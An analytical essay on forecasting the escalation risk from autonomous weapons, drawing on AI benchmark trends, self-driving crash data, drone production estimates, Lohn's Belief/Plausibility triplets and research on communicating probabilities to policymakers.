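The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The rate for other models was 6 points a year. A forecaster who started from the score of OpenAI's o1-mini that September, about 137, would have predicted about 150 for November 2026 at the slower rate and about 167 at the faster one. The record that month was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That is about half a year ahead of the faster trend.

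Pretraining loss, a second measure, changed more abruptly. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's own record of it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models tested on OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

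It isn't clear how long this will last or how much it matters. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the fast decline may be temporary. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. One score above a trend line also doesn't establish a new trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers see a break in the loss data but not in Epoch AI's index. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

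In April, before these November figures, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Professional forecasters have revised their views too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that members of its LEAP panel gave nine months apart. The panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people moved by less than one level, so the revisions were small.

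Such forecasts can become outdated quickly, as the panel's answers to a narrower question show. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had already happened by May.

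A mapping from test scores to risk can remain valid when AI improves faster or slower than expected, unlike a forecast for a particular year, because experts attach their estimates to a level of capability rather than a date. The panel's median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80 percent reliability on eight-hour tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. If armed forces were waiting for software of that standard, these three medians would give a nine-year range for when the risk would rise, before accounting for any uncertainty about the weapons themselves.

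High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's *Notes* describe a similar gap in programming, where software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

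### Failures that appeared only on the road

A forecaster needs a record of the boats' failures in service, but armed forces seldom publish such records. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) therefore looks at self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to US regulators. Cummings is an engineering professor and a former US Navy fighter pilot.

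The table gives her breakdown of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023.

| Cause | Share of crashes | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car probably reacted to an obstacle that wasn't there | 50% | No |
| Car handled another road user's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| Car missed a real obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| Car saw correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

In the typical crash of the first kind, the car brakes hard when nothing is in its way and the driver behind runs into it. The best-known crash of the second kind happened in San Francisco in 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her. It then lost track of her while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb.

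According to Cummings, engineers discovered the causes of 83 percent of the crashes only after the cars were on public roads. Extrapolating from earlier tests would have covered only the other 17 percent. She concludes that armed forces must test weapons physically, since simulations may never reveal such faults. She also notes that airlines solved many problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, but self-driving car companies now avoid sharing theirs.

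A forecaster can't calculate crash rates from the breakdown alone, because it gives shares of crashes but not the distance driven. The cars have also changed since 2023, and the percentages will probably become outdated sooner than the categories of failure. Cummings also argues that generative AI is too poor at spatial reasoning and mathematics for use in weapons, but some of the evidence comes from GPT-4, which is several generations old.

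A self-driving car that wrongly detects an obstacle brakes, which is usually the safer error, but a weapon that wrongly detects an attacker may fire. Companies also have remote staff who help when a car can't handle a situation, while an autonomous boat can't get that help if its radio link is jammed.

The largest difference is that an opponent may deliberately try to fool a weapon, whereas nobody designs shadows to fool a car, so road data don't capture this risk. Maas and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to lead to more use of decoys and deception. Once an opponent looks for inputs that the software gets wrong, the error rate measured in tests no longer reliably predicts the error rate in use. A system that fails once in 10,000 ordinary encounters might fail every time someone presents it with the right decoy. In peacetime the other navy has less reason to provoke an attack on its own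 boats, but it still has reason to probe how the weapons react, and a third party that wanted a war could try to provoke one.

### Production limits and drone swarms

The risk also depends on whether AI capabilities are turned into weapons in service. In 2023, Maas and colleagues argued that production limits made drone swarms unlikely to become a global catastrophic risk in the near term. They set the threshold for such a risk at a million deaths across several regions.

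Maas and colleagues considered an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that a small lethal drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones each kill one person and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million, roughly the price of a long-range nuclear missile. They contrasted this with a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Janes that armed forces worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But around five million civilian drones were sold in 2020, and Maas and colleagues acknowledged that a determined state could expand military production.

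That expansion has happened. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. The comparison with Janes is loose, because most Ukrainian drones are far smaller and cheaper than the aircraft armed forces were buying in 2019. But by Aguirre's arithmetic, killing a million people would take two million drones, which Ukraine could make in half a year at that rate.

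The number of drones is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2023. But most of these drones need a pilot and have a short range, and an attacker would have to get them past defences in several parts of the world. Maas and colleagues thought military AI was more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through swarms.

Their argument was about mass killing. Even if it still held in full, it would not rule out escalation, because a single boat could cause escalation by sinking the wrong ship. Production affects the risk by raising the number of weapons and so the number of encounters.

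### Better weapons, more encounters

More capable software should make fewer mistakes in each encounter, but it should also make armed forces want more of it, because improvement removes two obstacles to its use. Maas and colleagues observe that brittle performance limits the military use of new technologies and that prominent failures can slow their deployment.

The two effects combine in the example of the boats. Suppose better software cuts mistakes from one in 10,000 encounters to one in 50,000. If one navy then has ten times as many boats, encounters rise about tenfold. If both navies do, the number of pairs that can meet in the strait rises a hundredfold, and encounters might rise nearly as much.

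| Situation | Encounters a year | Mistaken attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, 40 boats each | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Better software, 40 boats each | 2,000 | 0.04 |
| Better software, one fleet ten times larger | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| Better software, both fleets ten times larger | 200,000 | 4 |

If 5 percent of mistaken attacks escalate, the yearly risk rises from 1 percent in the first row to about 18 percent in the last, even though each boat is five times as reliable. With fleets of that size, each boat would have to be a hundred times as reliable as in the first row to keep the risk at 1 percent.

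Governments' responses could also change in either direction. The less often a weapon malfunctions, the more reason a rival has to think somebody ordered an attack, even if the government responsible says it was a fault. But better software might keep better records, which could help that government prove that nobody ordered the attack.

The risk depends a good deal on what the new boats replace. It falls if they take over patrols from crews who make more mistakes, but boats sent to waters that nobody patrolled before add encounters. Benchmark scores don't show which case applies. Navies could find out by recording how many patrols the boats replaced and how many they added, along with every close encounter and mistaken firing.

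## Is a single probability the right form for the answer?

Two forecasters could both put the chance that a mistaken attack escalates at 2 percent, one after studying hundreds of comparable incidents and the other after finding almost none. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides this difference. Lohn is writing about AI catastrophes in general, but the argument applies at least as well to autonomous weapons. Most uncertainty about new risks is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance, and Lohn thinks probability is a poor tool for expressing it.

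### The half-seen die

Suppose a six-sided die has three sides that nobody has seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. Whether a roll will show a star is uncertain both because chance determines which side comes up and because nobody knows what is on the hidden sides.

Belief, in Lohn's technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so Belief in a star is 1/6, or 17 percent. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67 percent. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

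Belief (17 percent) and Plausibility (67 percent) differ because nobody has seen three of the die's six sides. If all six were visible, both would equal the probability.

Lohn writes such judgements as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

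The two forecasters who said 2 percent might have these triplets:

| | Hundreds of incidents | Almost no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.02, 0.98, 0] | [0.0002, 0.0098, 0.99] |
| Belief in escalation | 2% | 0.02% |
| Plausibility of escalation | 2% | 99% |
| Probability of escalation | 2% | 2% |

The first forecaster knows the odds and is uncertain only about the outcome. The second has very little evidence either way about whether an attack would escalate.

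The second forecaster's 2 percent depends on the assumption that the unknown 99 percent would turn out like the known 1 percent, because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between escalation and no escalation would instead give about 50 percent, close to what Laplace's rule gives with no trials. For someone with no evidence at all, [0, 0, 1], the formula gives zero divided by zero.

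Triplets can also help show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Both groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.05 percent, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against extinction. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn infers from their arguments that their Beliefs probably differed. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

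### Combining triplets

To combine the triplets of two experts with independent evidence, the analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. A product counts towards certainty of escalation if both parts favour escalation, or if one favours it and the other is ignorance. Certainty against escalation works the same way. The product of the two ignorance parts counts as ignorance, and the product of a part for and a part against counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

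Lohn applies both rules to two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85 and 80 percent.

| Treatment of the remainder | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Belief 32%, Plausibility 100% | Belief 32%, Plausibility 100% |
| All certainty against | Belief 4.2%, Plausibility 4.2% | Belief 3%, Plausibility 32% |
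| All certainty against, but each expert only 30% reliable | Belief 7.8%, Plausibility 58% | Belief 7.6%, Plausibility 59% |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief of 3 to 32 percent. An analyst who has only the experts' single figures has to guess which row applies.

The 4.2 percent is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats each expert's opinion as separate evidence against a catastrophe. That makes sense only if the evidence is separate. Two forecasters who both give the triplet [0.02, 0.98, 0] get a combined estimate of 0.04 percent, which would be absurd if both had read the same study. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean of odds and would keep the combined estimate at 2 percent.

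Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts contradict each other. R Project's *Zadeh Example* describes the best-known case, in which one doctor is 99 percent sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99 percent sure it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis neither doctor ruled out, Dempster's rule treats it as certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01 percent and assigns the rest to ignorance.

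A small change to the inputs nearly removes the problem. If each doctor moves 1 percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49 percent each, and the tumour falls from 100 percent to 1.5 percent. A method this sensitive to small changes needs careful handling. A panel could run into the same problem after a mistaken attack if one expert were almost sure that the weapon had malfunctioned, another were almost sure that its government had ordered the attack, and both allowed a slight chance that hackers had taken control.

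Lohn concedes that the choice of rules and their paradoxes are a serious shortcoming. Experts may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. He mainly claims that the terms help people think and communicate about risk, not that they make forecasts more accurate.

Another drawback of plausibility is that nearly everything about a new technology is plausible. If it is 99 percent plausible that autonomous weapons will start a war in a given strait, it may be just as plausible that they will prevent one there. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and motivate stronger policies. A minister who read such a number as a likelihood would be badly misled.

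### The case for a single number

Doubts about assigning probabilities to unique events are much older than AI. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that probabilities "are of no real value" unless they come from large amounts of reliable data. Many officials also worry about false precision. According to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), people often defend vague assessments by arguing that exact ones could bias analysts or decision-makers.

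The usual alternative to a number is a phrase, and people misread phrases. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30 percent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

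Vagueness also makes forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded each to the middle of a broader category, as if forecasters could choose from only a few phrases. Seven categories correspond roughly to the words US intelligence agencies use for probability, three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to "likely" and "unlikely". The table shows how much rounding raised the Brier score, a measure of error, on the median question.

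| Number of categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.2% | 10% |
| Three | 7.3% | 55% |
| Two | 22% | 142% |

The best forecasters lost the most, because their original numbers contained more information.

The results are less encouraging for small probabilities. In the seven-category version, every forecast from 0 to 14 percent became about 7 percent. This rounding raised superforecasters' median error by 32 percent but slightly reduced it for forecasters as a whole. Most published estimates of escalation fall in that range, where an ordinary forecaster's choice between 1 and 10 percent may be no more informative than the word "remote". Superforecasters could make useful distinctions there, but the questions they answered closed in 76 days on average, not years.

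Writing a probability down as a number also lets other people dispute it, whether or not it is accurate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) observe in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that beliefs about unique events are the foundation of policy decisions. A navy that refuses to spend $1 million to remove the risk of a $1 billion loss is acting as if that risk were below 0.1 percent, even if nobody has written the figure down.

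### Ranges

For a single decision that can't wait, a range such as "0.1 to 10 percent" may add less than it seems to. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that saying a probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range conveys the same expected value as giving the midpoint.

A range matters more when the event could happen repeatedly. Suppose one forecaster is sure that each mistaken attack has a 5 percent chance of escalating. Another thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 percent, which also averages 5 percent. Over twenty attacks, the first forecaster puts the chance of at least one escalation at 64 percent, and the second puts it at 45 percent. If all twenty pass without escalation, the first still says 5 percent for the next attack, while the second drops to 1.2 percent. Reporting only "5 percent" would leave out how much each forecaster would revise the estimate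 in response to events.

Ranges can be ambiguous too. The midpoint of 0.1 to 10 percent is about 5 percent, but if a forecaster considers 0.1 to 1 percent as likely as 1 to 10 percent, their average is closer to 2 percent. Readers also need to know whether the ends are one person's limits or the lowest and highest answers from a panel. A panel's range, such as the one from the nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues, shows how much the experts disagreed, and the true risk could lie outside it.

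Lohn objects to full probability distributions, which give a weight to every value in a range, because they impose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. Belief and Plausibility avoid this problem, but they are not always the ends of a range. In Lohn's example of two experts who estimate 15 and 20 percent, Dempster's rule could put both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2 percent, lower than either expert's estimate.

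For leaders with little time, the Carnegie Endowment researchers suggest a simpler approach in which intelligence agencies attach the individual estimates to any agreed figure, and leaders ask each adviser how escalation would most likely happen. If three advisers all say 10 percent but each describes a different route to war, their agreement is weaker than it looks.

### What a decision needs

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on what it is for. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of a war by a fifth. If *p* is the probability of the war and *L* is the loss it would cause, the most a government should pay for the safeguard is 0.2 × *p* × *L*. For a hypothetical loss of $100 billion, that limit is $20 million if *p* is 0.1 percent and $2 billion if *p* is 10 percent, a hundredfold difference.

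A range can still be good enough. A safeguard that costs $5 million is worth buying wherever the risk falls in the range, while one that costs $5 billion never is. The government needs a better estimate only for costs in between, and even then a panel can answer a narrower question. For a $200 million safeguard, it has to judge only whether the risk is above or below 1 percent.

Belief and Plausibility don't settle such a choice on their own. For the forecaster with almost no evidence, the limit is $4 million using Belief, $400 million using the 2 percent probability and almost $20 billion using Plausibility. The government has to pick a limit in between, which amounts to choosing a single probability. The triplet is more useful for deciding whether to pay for research first, because there is much more to learn when ignorance is 99 percent than when the 2 percent estimate is well documented.

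Choosing between safeguards can be easier than deciding how much to spend on them. If two safeguards reduce the same risk, the better buy is the one that cuts it by a larger percentage per dollar, whatever *p* and *L* are. Carnegie's participants agreed fairly well on which steps mattered most, even though they disagreed enormously about the total risk.

Williams and colleagues' survey has real examples, all about nuclear catastrophe. The proposals included a secure communications network between leaders of nuclear-armed states, reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake, and the agreement described earlier on AI in nuclear command. The table gives median answers.

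| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Percentage points removed, experts | Percentage points removed, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AI assessment and pause | 20% | 7% | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The experts estimated absolute reductions 5 to 13 times larger than the superforecasters did, so the two groups would support very different budgets. But both groups ranked the communications network first and the failsafe reviews second among the policies they most wanted to see.

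A ranking of safeguards is less reliable if they act on different routes to war. Better target recognition reduces malfunctions, while a hotline mainly affects how governments respond afterwards, including to attacks that somebody ordered. Which prevents more wars depends on how much of the risk comes from malfunctions. People may also disagree about whether a safeguard helps at all. About one participant in twelve thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would make catastrophe more likely, partly because it could slow the American response in a crisis. Requiring human approval for every shot by an armed boat could divide a panel in the same way.

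Governments will face such choices in the talks they agreed to in Geneva in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks are meant to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but do not commit them to binding rules.

### The 50 percent estimate of 2022

Leaders do act on such probability estimates. One example is the American estimate for Kherson, though it concerned deliberate nuclear use, not autonomous weapons. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which summarises Bob Woodward's book *War*, reports that the assessed chance of Russia using nuclear weapons rose from 5 percent to 10 and then to 50. The 50 percent figure applied only if Ukraine surrounded the 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson.

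President Biden told his national security adviser to contact the Russians and sent Vladimir Putin a warning of "catastrophic consequences". The US defence secretary called his Russian counterpart, and Biden asked China's president, Xi Jinping, to help deter Putin. A US official separately confirmed that intelligence reports had raised concern and that leaders across the government were told to make such calls. The Carnegie researchers also quote Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, on why Washington hesitated to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. He said that "even if the possibility went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing was more serious.

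The condition on the 50 percent estimate is easily lost in retelling. The New York Times' *Biden's Armageddon Moment* gives a similar figure but makes it conditional on a different event, Ukrainian forces breaking through Russian lines and seeming about to retake Crimea. If either event had a 10 percent chance of happening and Russia would not use nuclear weapons otherwise, a 50 percent conditional risk would mean a 5 percent overall risk. Biden could therefore take the estimate seriously and still say of Putin in a television interview that October, "I don't think he will", as the Carnegie Endowment's *To Avert Armageddon, Push for a Cease-Fire in Ukraine* records.

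Nobody can score the estimate, because Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukraine could surround them. Even if Ukraine had surrounded them and no nuclear attack had followed, the American warnings might have prevented one.

People also tend to say fifty percent when they have no idea. That answer could stand for [0.5, 0.5, 0], with strong evidence on both sides, or [0.05, 0.05, 0.9], with hardly any evidence on either. According to the New York Times, American intelligence had picked up a senior Russian commander discussing the logistics of a nuclear detonation, but had no evidence that Russia was moving weapons. Answers to Lohn's two extra questions would have included both facts alongside the number. Warning Moscow had so little downside that it made sense under either triplet, but withholding weapons from Ukraine had a serious downside, so that decision depended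 much more on how well founded the estimate was.
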